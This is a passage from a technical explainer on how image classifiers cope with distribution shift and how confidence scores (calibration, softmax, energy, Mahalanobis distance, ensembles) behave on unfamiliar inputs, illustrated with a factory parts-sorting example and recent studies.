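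They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with almost no renditions. It scored 17.8% on cleaned-up tests of renditions, compared with 39.6% for a network trained on 57 million unsorted web images. The first network scored higher on natural pictures, 39.7% against 37.0%, so it was not worse in general. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8%. The proportional loss of accuracy on renditions was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that much larger sets would show it too.

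A classifier can still generalise somewhat to a style missing from its training data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the styles in CLIP's training data while keeping its size comparable. Trained almost entirely on photographs, CLIP classified 19.5% of sketches correctly. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches from the test's source, raised this to 30.1%. Adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%, so the other styles alone produced a little over two fifths of the total gain. They did not help with very crude drawings, which shared few features with them.

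Adding training images in a new style for only some classes can lower accuracy on the others in that style. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers in the test. In the first case, the network had apparently learned that a sketch always belongs to one of the classes it had seen sketched. If the factory's engineers photographed only scratched parts under the dim lamp, the classifier might learn that a dark picture means a scratch.

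Both explanations are partly right, but the second accounts for more of CLIP's advantage on renditions. A web-trained model is a good starting point for an operator if the web has plenty of pictures like those in the application.

### Current models and the gaps that remain

Most of the gap has closed on the tests that exposed older networks' weaknesses. *Perception Encoder* (2025) presents a CLIP-style model that Meta trained on 5.4 billion image–text pairs and then on videos. Without task-specific training, it scored 76.5% on ImageNet sketches, where a small version of the original CLIP scored 42.3%. It scored 88.2% on household objects in unusual positions, compared with 44.1% for the small CLIP, and 92.6% on photographs selected because an older network misclassified them, compared with 31.4%. It scored 85.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Some of the shifted tests have far fewer classes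 than ImageNet's 1,000, so the higher scores don't mean that the model handles strange pictures better than ordinary ones. It did less well on satellite images (75.8%) and aircraft types (78.2%), although this may be partly because those categories are harder to tell apart.

General-purpose language models that accept images have also become competent classifiers. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested five of them on ImageNet and relabelled the images in 625 classes. With the original labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.4% and the best network trained on ImageNet scored 90.1%. Correcting the labels changed the scores to 82.4% and 90.0%, so wrong labels had caused almost half of the gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score probably understates what current models can do.

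Larger gaps persist in medical images. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, examined twelve networks pretrained on large collections of tissue images. They grouped image patches by similarity and held out whole groups, so the test patches looked unlike the training patches. The strongest networks lost about 0.07 in AUROC on average, while some older or smaller ones lost up to 0.36. Accuracy on the held-out groups stopped improving beyond about 600 million parameters. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on degraded pictures, also finds that larger models are not necessarily more robust.

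The features these tissue networks produce still partly reflect which hospital the tissue came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' comparison of 20 such networks. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no network was fully robust. Networks with more training data tended to score higher. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at new hospitals.

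### Retraining on recent data

If conditions keep changing, a developer can collect new labelled examples and train again. Retraining on local patients coincided with better results for Epic's sepsis model, but retraining can also make a good model worse. Jeon, Tian and colleagues tested retraining with 546 camera traps that had each run for at least six months (*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, 2026). They divided each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, trained on everything up to the end of one period, and tested on the next.

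BioCLIP 2 is a CLIP-style model that can recognise more than 800,000 species. Without retraining, it exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. In a detailed comparison of 20 cameras, it averaged 75.8%. Straightforward fine-tuning on all the pictures collected so far lowered this average to 53.2%, and accuracy at one camera fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

Jeon and colleagues identify two main causes. A camera photographs only the animals that happen to appear, so a period may contain hundreds of pictures of one species and none of another, but the accuracy measure counts each species equally. The species and the background also change from one period to the next. A training method that changed fewer of the model's weights and adjusted the loss for rare species raised the average to 82.2%, but it did worse than the original model at five of the 20 cameras.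 Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell beforehand which cameras need an updated model.

The factory's engineers would face the same problem if a month's photographs contained 30 dented parts among a million good ones. They should keep the old model, compare it with the retrained one on parts from after the retraining period, and switch only if the retrained model does better on each kind of damage. Inspectors will still need to check and label some parts for this comparison.

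### Inputs whose correct label is not on the list

These methods help a classifier choose among its existing labels. Even with more photographs, darkened copies, web pretraining and monthly retraining, the factory's classifier would still have to call a cracked part good, scratched or dented. Retraining would help only after someone had noticed the cracks, added a label for them and collected examples. With a CLIP-style model, adding the text "a cracked metal part" might be enough, but someone would still have to think of including cracks.

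Of the ImageNet pictures that Kisel and colleagues relabelled, 4.3% showed nothing that any of the dataset's 1,000 labels correctly described. The researchers counted every answer to these pictures as right because they had no basis for marking any answer wrong. Excluding these pictures would lower GPT-4o's score from 82.4% to about 81.6%.

A language model that answers in free text could describe the part as "cracked" even if that label isn't on a list it was given. But sorting software that accepts only three labels must convert the answer into one of them. Kisel and colleagues converted answers by choosing the class name closest in meaning. For one model, Qwen3-VL, this produced a correct class for 39% of the answers that were not on the list of classes. At the factory, the same method could change a correct "cracked" to "scratched".

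## What a confidence score should do on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence score is a number that indicates how much to trust a single prediction. A classifier without a "cracked" label can still prevent a mistake by giving a cracked part a low score. The score is usually the highest softmax probability, but it can be any number computed from the input, such as the distance to the nearest training photograph.

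People want several things from a confidence score. It should match how often the predictions are right, even after a distribution shift. It should be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, lower for inputs of a new class, and lower still as inputs get farther from the training data. It should distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, and it should not drop because of a change that the classifier handles correctly. A score can have one of these properties and lack others, and some of the properties conflict.

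### Calibration that survives a shift

A score is calibrated if, among all the predictions that receive a score of c, a share c is correct:

P(correct | score = c) = c, for every c

Nobody can check this on a single part, which the classifier sorts either rightly or wrongly. Engineers instead take a large labelled set, group the predictions into bins by score, and compare the average score in each bin with the share that is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions nᵢ out of n:

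ECE = Σ (nᵢ/n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose 10,000 parts are split into two bins by confidence score. The first holds 8,000 parts with an average score of 98%, and 97% of them are sorted correctly. The second holds 2,000 parts with an average score of 80%, and 70% of them are sorted correctly. The ECE is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points. Both bins are overconfident because their average scores exceed their accuracy; if the scores were lower than the accuracy, the bins would be underconfident. Because an average can hide a large gap in one bin, Valdenegro-Toro suggests that cautious users also look at the largest gap, which here is 10 points.

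A calibrated score lets an operator estimate errors without labels. If the scores for a day's 50,000 parts average 99%, about 500 parts are in the wrong bin. But a score calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated when the inputs shift. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 90% has zero calibration error. If half the inputs shift and accuracy on that half falls to 50%, overall accuracy drops to 70% while every score stays at 90%. On 50,000 parts a day, the operator would expect 5,000 errors and get 15,000.

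In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) wrote that confidence should fall as a shift lowers accuracy, so that the calibration error stays about the same. They tested this on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by distorting the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They compared the plain softmax probability with several methods meant to improve on it. One was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen to give good calibration on held-out familiar data. Another was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

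Calibration got worse with stronger distortion whatever the method. Temperature scaling had a low ECE on mild distortions but a much higher one on strong distortions, presumably because the constant suited only the familiar pictures. The calibration of ensembles worsened least, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so the advantage did not come from size alone. In a further test on predicting ad clicks, temperature scaling left the probabilities worse than no correction once the data had shifted. Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 lecture notes reproduce the main result on several datasets, with ECE rising as the distortion gets more severe and rising least for ensembles.

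*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and that their ECE falls as distortion increases, while that of older models rises. The newer models' ECE may fall simply because their accuracy starts above their confidence and drops faster. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, a gap of 15 points. If distortion cuts its accuracy to 78% and its confidence to 70%, the gap shrinks to 8 points, even though confidence has fallen by less than half as much as accuracy. With enough further distortion, such a model would become overconfident too.

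Larger shifts still produce very large calibration errors. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected ImageNet classifiers had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55 percentage points on sketches. A model that averaged 80% confidence but was right less than 25% of the time would have an ECE this high. The paper's proposed correction often reduced the error to under 15 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that two standard corrections left large calibration errors when clouds covered part of the image.

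In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and examined their calibration under real shifts, such as new scanners and new hospitals. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles again helped. For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few pictures unrelated to the task (photographs of textures) to the calibration data. Methods designed for shifts were not necessarily much better than simple ones. Better calibration on shifted data also often meant worse calibration on familiar data, so an operator may have to decide which matters more.

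Language models can state their confidence in words, but this confidence may not reflect a shift in the inputs either. Valdenegro-Toro includes an example from Borszukovszki and colleagues, who in 2025 showed the model Claude a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto at increasing levels of blur and asked where it was. Claude named the bridge in the sharp picture but placed blurrier versions at Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% across all six versions. This example illustrates the problem, but one picture and an older model are not enough to establish how common it is.

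### Ranking correct predictions above wrong ones

Suppose the factory's inspectors have time to check 1,000 of the day's 50,000 parts, and the classifier missorts 500. If they pick parts at random, they will find about 10 of the mistakes. If every wrong prediction had a lower score than every correct one, checking the 1,000 lowest scores would find all 500. AUROC measures this ordering as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The constant score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

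Scores can also rank predictions correctly but have the wrong values. Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the inspectors would check the same parts, but a prediction that should have a score of 90% would have 45%.

Some measures depend on both properties. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. For the constant score of 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the score is instead 1 for 80% of the parts, all correctly sorted, and 0.5 for the rest, half of them correctly sorted, accuracy is still 90% and the calibration error still zero. But the Brier score drops to 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, because the score now separates the safe predictions from the doubtful ones.

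Rounding can make a confidence score rank inputs badly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that with one network, 32-bit arithmetic rounded the top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so all of those pictures tied for the highest confidence. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95 without changing the network or its predictions.

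A confidence score can also fail because of a shift, and choosing the most accurate model does not prevent this. *Beyond Accuracy* ordered its satellite-image models by accuracy and then by how well their confidence ranked their own errors. On clean images the two orderings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and −1 is a complete reversal. Under clouds or sensor noise the correlation fell as low as −0.53, so in the worst conditions the more accurate models tended to have confidence scores that ranked their errors less well.

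### Lower scores for new classes

A confidence score can't be usefully calibrated on cracked parts alone, because every available label is wrong. The only calibrated score would be zero, and a classifier that could reliably give zero would already have recognised the crack. A weaker, more practical requirement is that new-class inputs should score lower than familiar ones. AUROC again provides the test, now measuring how well the score separates familiar inputs from new-class inputs. The familiar inputs include those the classifier gets wrong.

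A confidence score can rank familiar parts well and still fail on unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example with two features, the classifier gave the crack a higher score than a typical scratch. The same classifier could give low scores to all its mistakes on good, scratched and dented parts, so an inspector who tested it only on those parts would find nothing wrong.

Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most of the methods they compared still produced confident predictions. They also trained networks to sort messages from ten internet discussion groups, then tested them on messages from ten other groups and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods were most uncertain about the unrelated sentences, but only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the other discussion groups than about the familiar ones. Messages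 from the other groups were harder to recognize as unfamiliar, presumably because they were written in the same style as the training messages.

A confidence score with a high AUROC can still be high on some unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro's digit network separates clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.97, yet it was nearly certain about some pictures of clothing. AUROC is an average over pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so an operator who must not let a single cracked part through cannot rely on it.

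### Scores that fall with distance

The farther an input lies from the training data, the less reason there is to expect the fitted rule to work, so the confidence score should fall with distance and not rise again. To test this, engineers choose a measure of distance, sort inputs by it and plot the average score. The test should include very distant inputs because a faulty sensor can produce values that no photograph of a real part would contain. Hein and colleagues proved that the softmax confidence of ReLU networks does not meet this requirement far from the training data.

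*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) gives an example of the desired behaviour. Manchingal's network can assign belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Its uncertainty was low for a handwritten 3 rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and high beyond that. The example covers only one digit and one kind of change, but it shows that a network's uncertainty can respond to distance from the training data in roughly the right way.

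Whether a score based directly on distance has this property depends on how one measures distance. *phepy* (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) uses toy problems small enough to draw. In one, the training points form two groups along a straight line, and anything off the line is unfamiliar. A one-class support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary around data, gave the highest confidence at the centre of each group, with confidence falling gradually in the area around it. Some points off the line but near a group's centre got higher confidence than points on the line but farther out.

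In another toy problem, the training points lie around a wavy ring, with none inside. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how far an input is from the centre of a single bell-shaped cloud fitted to the training data, allowing for the cloud's spread in each direction. It worked well on the line but failed on the ring, because the ring's empty centre is also the centre of the fitted cloud. An input there gets a distance of about zero, so it looks more familiar than the training points.

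### Whether distance predicts error

A confidence score could fall steadily with distance and still predict mistakes poorly if the classifier handles many distant inputs well and many nearby ones badly. Two studies from 2026 tested this outside the toy problems.

Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, trained classifiers to recognise security flaws in code. Their data consist of 8,065 pairs of C and C++ code fragments, each pair showing a function before and after a programmer repaired a flaw. The two versions can differ by as little as one added check, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising the project or the coding style. Some of the 845 test pairs resembled the training data. Others had a new pattern of repair, came from projects absent from the training data, or concerned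 flaws disclosed in 2024, later than those in training. For each fragment, the researchers took the features from an early layer of CodeBERT, a network pretrained on code, and measured the distance to the nearest training example.

They then divided the test fragments into ten equal groups by distance. The fine-tuned CodeBERT was right 83.4% of the time in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest. With 169 fragments per group, the latter is indistinguishable from guessing. But distance only weakly predicted individual mistakes. A random fragment the classifier got wrong was farther out than a random one it got right only 59.3% of the time. Both results can hold because the classifier made many mistakes at every distance. It was right only 61.4% of the time overall, and most fragments were neither very near nor very far.

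The researchers had also adapted a second model, the language model Qwen2.5-Coder, to the same task. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest group to 53.9% in the farthest, but its average confidence fell only from about 81% to about 78%. Distance therefore provided information that the model's confidence lacked, even though it ranked this model's errors even less well, with an AUROC of 0.556.

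The kind of shift may matter as well as its size. The flaws disclosed in 2024 were the farthest from the training data on average, but CodeBERT did worse on the new projects, where it was right about 51.7% of fragments, against 57.4% for the 2024 flaws. Each group has fewer than 300 fragments, so that difference could be chance. The differences between kinds of flaw are less likely to be chance. Flaws in which a program writes outside its allotted memory and flaws in which it uses memory it has already released were almost equally far from the training data, at average distances of 0.55 and 0.57. The classifier was right about 72.2% of fragments involving the first kind and 54.2% of those involving the second. Ievtushenko and colleagues suggest that a short fragment seldom contains enough to trace when memory was released. If so, fragments of the second kind would be hard to classify whatever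 their distance from the training data.

*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more typical industrial problem. The researchers had sensor readings from 57 gas turbines but measurements of nitrogen oxides, a pollutant, from only one. Their model predicts a quantity instead of a class, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Training pushed the confidence towards exp(−e/5), where e is the size of the error. This target is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0.37 for an error of 5 units.

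On the turbine with measurements, more confident predictions had smaller errors. The average error was 0.202 over all predictions, 0.117 over the most confident half and 0.070 over the most confident tenth. As Mahalanobis distance increased, average confidence fell from 0.79 for the nearest readings to 0.49 much farther out, then rose to 0.55 in the next group. That group has only 66 sequences of readings, so the rise may mean little.

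On the other 56 turbines, average confidence fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and then stayed between 0.46 and 0.48 in all the more distant groups. Potts and colleagues attribute the inconsistency at the largest distances to small samples. That is plausible for the last few groups, but the levelling off begins in groups of 9,912 and 3,801 sequences, so it seems more likely that the score stops responding to distance.

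Distance also conflicted with the other signals on which predictions to trust. Potts and colleagues combined distance, confidence and two measures of uncertainty into a trust score. On the 56 turbines, the predictions with the lowest trust scores were, on average, slightly closer to the training data than those with the highest. Even among readings that the distance measure counted as familiar, the model's margins of error were nearly eight times as wide as on the turbine it was trained on. Without emissions measurements from those turbines, nobody can tell which signal was right.

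Both studies suggest using distance as a warning about groups of inputs. If next month's photographs lie much farther out than last month's, the factory has good reason to label a sample of the new ones. Distance alone is a weak guide for deciding about a single part.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose half of the factory's inspectors call a part with a faint mark good and the other half call it scratched. The training photographs include hundreds of such marks. A probability of 50% for each label is then correct, and would still be correct after another million photographs. The classifier might also give a crack 50% for each of two labels, but it would do so because nothing in the training data determines the answer.

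Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second kind epistemic. Manchingal defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness, and epistemic uncertainty as the kind that comes from limited, biased or incomplete training data. The randomness is irreducible only relative to the measurements, since a sharper camera might show what the faint mark is. The distinction matters to an operator because the remedies differ. More labelled photographs would help with cracks but not with faint marks, which need a better camera or a clearer rule about what counts as a scratch.

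An ensemble offers one way to separate the two. Suppose several networks each give a probability pₘ that a part is scratched rather than dented, and their average is p̄. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is greatest at 0.25 when p̄ is one half. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each network, and the second is the disagreement between them. If ten networks all give 50%, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from the first term, which suggests an ambiguous part. If five give 95% and five give 5%, 0.2025 of the total comes from disagreement, which suggests an unfamiliar part. The average is 50% and the total is 0.25 in both cases, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish them.

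Valdenegro-Toro describes a test for whether such a separation works. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows and should be higher for inputs outside it, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. Aleatoric uncertainty can also be checked against a known answer if several people label each input. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses data that includes the distribution of labels people gave each input. If six of ten inspectors call a mark a scratch, the target is 60%. A dataset that records only the majority label would instead reward the classifier for moving towards 100%.

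The two kinds of uncertainty have been hard to separate in practice. Jaeger and colleagues ran each network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off, which approximates an ensemble with less computation. On familiar data, where ambiguity dominates, the average uncertainty within runs generally worked better than the disagreement between runs, as expected. Disagreement should have worked better on shifted data and new classes, but it did not do better on either. They concluded that their experiments gave no clear way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

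Part of the reason is that networks trained on the same photographs can make the same mistake. If all ten classify the crack as a scratch with 99% confidence, both terms are close to zero. Li and colleagues argue that this problem has no easy fix, because a classifier may never have learned the features that would reveal an input as unfamiliar. Its uncertainty is about which known label fits best, not whether the input is familiar. They call detecting unfamiliar inputs with such classifiers fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong in practice, since simple scores catch most of the clothing in Valdenegro-Toro's test, but it is a sound objection to treating low uncertainty as evidence that an input is familiar.

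### No penalty for harmless changes

The classifier may still sort most parts correctly under the factory's ageing lamp, and its confidence score for those parts should stay high. To test this, engineers can darken labelled photographs, keep the ones the classifier still gets right, and measure what share of them score below the threshold for sending a part to an inspector. That share should be about the same as it was before darkening.

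If the dim light lowers accuracy from 99% to 97%, a calibrated score should drop by two points on average. A score that drops by 50 points would be badly underconfident, and if it triggered a review of every part, the inspectors would check 48,500 correctly sorted parts a day. After a week they would probably switch the warning off, and would then get no warning when cracked parts arrived.

This requirement conflicts with the need for low scores on new classes. A dark photograph of a scratch and a normal photograph of a crack both differ from the training data. The engineers know that the crack matters and the brightness doesn't, but the model can't learn this from training photographs that contain neither cracks nor dim light. Making the score more sensitive to departures from the training data will catch more cracks but also reject more dark photographs. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports experiments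 in which models had difficulty distinguishing shifted inputs of known classes from inputs of unseen classes.

Jaeger and colleagues found a trade-off between two scores, the top softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance, computed for the same type of network. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. In one test the classifier sorted objects into broad categories, and some pictures showed kinds it had not seen in training, as if a classifier that knows dogs were shown a new breed. The softmax probability gave an average error rate of 7.0% and the distance 15.8%. On tissue images from a new hospital the rates were 6.3% and 9.5%. When the test instead mixed familiar pictures with pictures of objects from new classes, the distance did better, at 22.2% against 25.5%, though it did slightly worse when the new class was house numbers.

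Training on darkened copies reduces the conflict by making the score less likely to react to dim light, but this method only helps with harmless changes that someone has thought of.

### Whether to flag unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Behind this conflict is a disagreement about what the score is for. One group of researchers wants it to flag every input from outside the training distribution. Another wants it to flag the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, wherever they come from. The goals overlap, but they differ in two of the five cases that the factory can meet:

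| Part | Classifier's answer | Goal: flag OOD inputs | Goal: flag wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched, normal light | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Scratched, normal light | Wrong | Accept | Flag |
| Scratched, dim light | Right | Flag | Accept |
| Scratched, dim light | Wrong | Flag | Flag |
| Cracked | Wrong whatever it is | Flag | Flag |

Jaeger and colleagues argue for the second goal. They say that most papers on OOD detection aim to catch a classifier's failures but instead test whether the score separates one dataset from another. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed it has never seen, an OOD detection test counts accepting that answer as a mistake. If it mislabels an ordinary bear, the same test rewards the score for accepting the wrong answer. They also object that "outlier" has no clear meaning for gradual changes.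 Nobody can say how dim a photograph must be before it stops being in-distribution, but the classifier's answer can still be checked against the label.

In the vulnerability study, distance from the training data separated unfamiliar code from familiar code with an AUROC of 0.739, but wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.593. Someone who treated the first figure as a measure of safety would greatly overestimate how well distance detects wrong answers.

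There are good reasons for the first goal too. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the classifier, so the set of errors to flag changes with every retraining, while a cracked part remains a new kind of part. A right answer on an unfamiliar input may also be luck. A classifier that has learned to associate darkness with scratches will call every part photographed under the old lamp "scratched", which is right for the scratched parts and wrong for the good ones. Flagging only the errors would miss this fault for as long as only scratched parts arrived. The company's main evidence that the system works is the factory's test score, which applies only to inputs like those in the test.

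*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) treats detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as related but separate problems, which seems right, because users need scores for different purposes. The score used to control the arm that pushes parts into bins should track errors, because the arm may be about to push a part into the wrong bin. Engineers collecting photographs for the next round of training need a score that identifies unfamiliar ones, including those the classifier got right. So does anyone who has to show that the system is still operating in the conditions for which the company tested it.

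A hospital might need both answers, one after the other. When a new scanner arrives, nobody knows how accurate the classifier will be on its images, so it is prudent to flag them all. Once the hospital has checked a few hundred against a specialist's diagnosis and found the usual accuracy, flagging every image would only create work, and the score should go back to picking out probable mistakes.

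An operator can report the two answers as separate numbers. The turbine system of Potts and colleagues reports a trust score for each prediction and, separately, how many sensor readings fall outside the range seen in training. The factory could do the same, using one number to decide where the part goes and the other to decide whether an engineer looks at the photograph.

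## How confidence scores are computed and where each one fails

The factory's engineers can compute a score from the classifier's logits, from the features behind the logits, from the disagreement between several networks, or from a separate model of the photographs. They can also change the training to make the scores more useful. Each method works on some unfamiliar parts and fails on others, and the extra computation ranges from almost none to training ten networks.

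### The highest softmax probability

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which the classifier computes anyway. Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, is also computed from these probabilities, but it uses all of them and is highest when they are equal. The two scores can rank inputs in almost exactly the same order, as Gogulapati (2026) found in *ShiftGuard* for 10,000 photographs in ten classes.

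Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(oⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(oₖ/T)

Engineers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out familiar photographs. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the corrections it compared, and often the most effective.

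Temperature scaling does little for the cracked part. The toy classifier with two features earlier gave a typical scratch a probability of 99.5% and a crack 99.98%. With T = 2 these fall to 91.6% and 98.3%, so the crack still scores higher. If a classifier has only two classes, no T can change which of two inputs scores higher, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the logits, and T divides every gap by the same number. With more classes the order can change, but T is fitted only on familiar photographs, so nothing in the fitting favors giving unfamiliar ones lower scores.

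### The energy score

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and the energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −T log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/T)

T is usually 1, and a higher energy means that the input is more likely to be unfamiliar. Logits of 9, 7 and 6 and logits of −6, −8 and −9 both give a top probability of 84%, but their energies are −9.17 and 5.83. With T = 1 the two scores are related by

log(top probability) = top logit + E(x)

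so the softmax score is the energy with the top logit added back, which cancels the level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, gives an example in which a familiar picture and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

The energy takes as little computation as the softmax probability. Its weakness is that the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that ordinary training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, but nothing in that training raises the energy of unfamiliar ones. The scratch, with logits of −1.4, 6 and 0.6, has an energy of −6.0, and the crack,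 with logits of −3.4, 9 and 0.6, has an energy of −9.0. The crack therefore appears more familiar than the scratch, as it does under the softmax probability.

### Distance between features

A distance score skips the logits and uses the features from which the network computes them. Engineers run the training photographs through the finished network once. They record the average features of each class, μ꜀, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread and vary together around those averages. If z is the list of features for a new photograph, its squared Mahalanobis distance is

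d²(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)

When the features vary independently, this means dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. Suppose scratched parts have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for the line feature ℓ, and a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for the shading feature s. The scratch has ℓ = 2 and s = 0.2, so d² = 0² + (−1)² = 1. The crack has ℓ = 3 and s = 0.2, so d² = 2.5² + (−1)² = 7.25, assuming the other two classes are farther away.

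| Part | Top probability | Energy | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 99.5% | −6.0 | 1 |
| Crack | 99.98% | −9.0 | 7.25 |

If the features of scratched parts follow a bell curve, 95% of those parts have a squared distance below 5.99, so a threshold of 5.99 would flag the crack. An unusually dark line raises the "scratched" logit, so the first two scores indicate higher confidence, but it also increases the part's distance from the scratched parts in the training data.

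A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from z to the features of the k-th closest training photograph. It doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve, so it can flag an input in the empty centre of a ring of training points as unfamiliar, which the Mahalanobis distance failed to do. But with 512 features per photograph, the factory would have to store and search about 51 million numbers, compared with about 264,000 for the three averages and the matrix used by the Mahalanobis distance.

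Both scores fail if the features don't preserve the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from language models, which compute a list of features for each token (a word or part of a word). A common method averages these lists over the text and takes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Suppose that every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so the distance cannot separate the two groups.

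Hofmann and colleagues replaced the plain average with learned weighted averages and tested them on a model that summarises BBC news. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar texts, then measured the share of unfamiliar texts it accepted (FPR95). Across four other sources, this share was 39.7% with the plain average and 4.7% with the new method. But on a translation model, the new method only lowered the best earlier figure from 77.1% to 70.4%.

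Earlier layers of a network may keep differences that the last layer drops. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines distances from several layers. Setting each layer's weight requires samples of unfamiliar inputs, which the factory may not have.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

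With an ensemble, the engineers can use the highest average probability as the score, or measure how far the networks disagree. The variance used earlier for two classes has a counterpart for any number of classes, with H for entropy:

H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

Ten networks cost ten times as much to train and to run, and can still share a confident mistake.

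Li and colleagues object that the disagreement would disappear with unlimited familiar data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. To illustrate, they fitted a final layer to sort airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet, and estimated a range of plausible weights for that layer. As they added training data, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single set of weights.

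The argument is less convincing for whole networks than for a final layer on fixed features, which has few weights, all of which enough data will determine. The 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained on ImageNet had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but differed widely on pixelated ones. A large training set had not removed the differences.

When a language model classifies by writing its label as text, developers can score its confidence by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer, asking the model to state a probability, or asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared such scores on ratings of 314 conversations. Token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.623.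 Agreement between answers scored 0.672, and asking the model to re-examine its reasoning before stating a probability scored 0.687. The best method, which scored 0.740, asked for a probability for every possible rating after the same re-examination and lowered the confidence if much of the probability lay on distant ratings. The researchers used models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, and the results do not show how the scores behave on unfamiliar inputs.

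### Training on sample outliers

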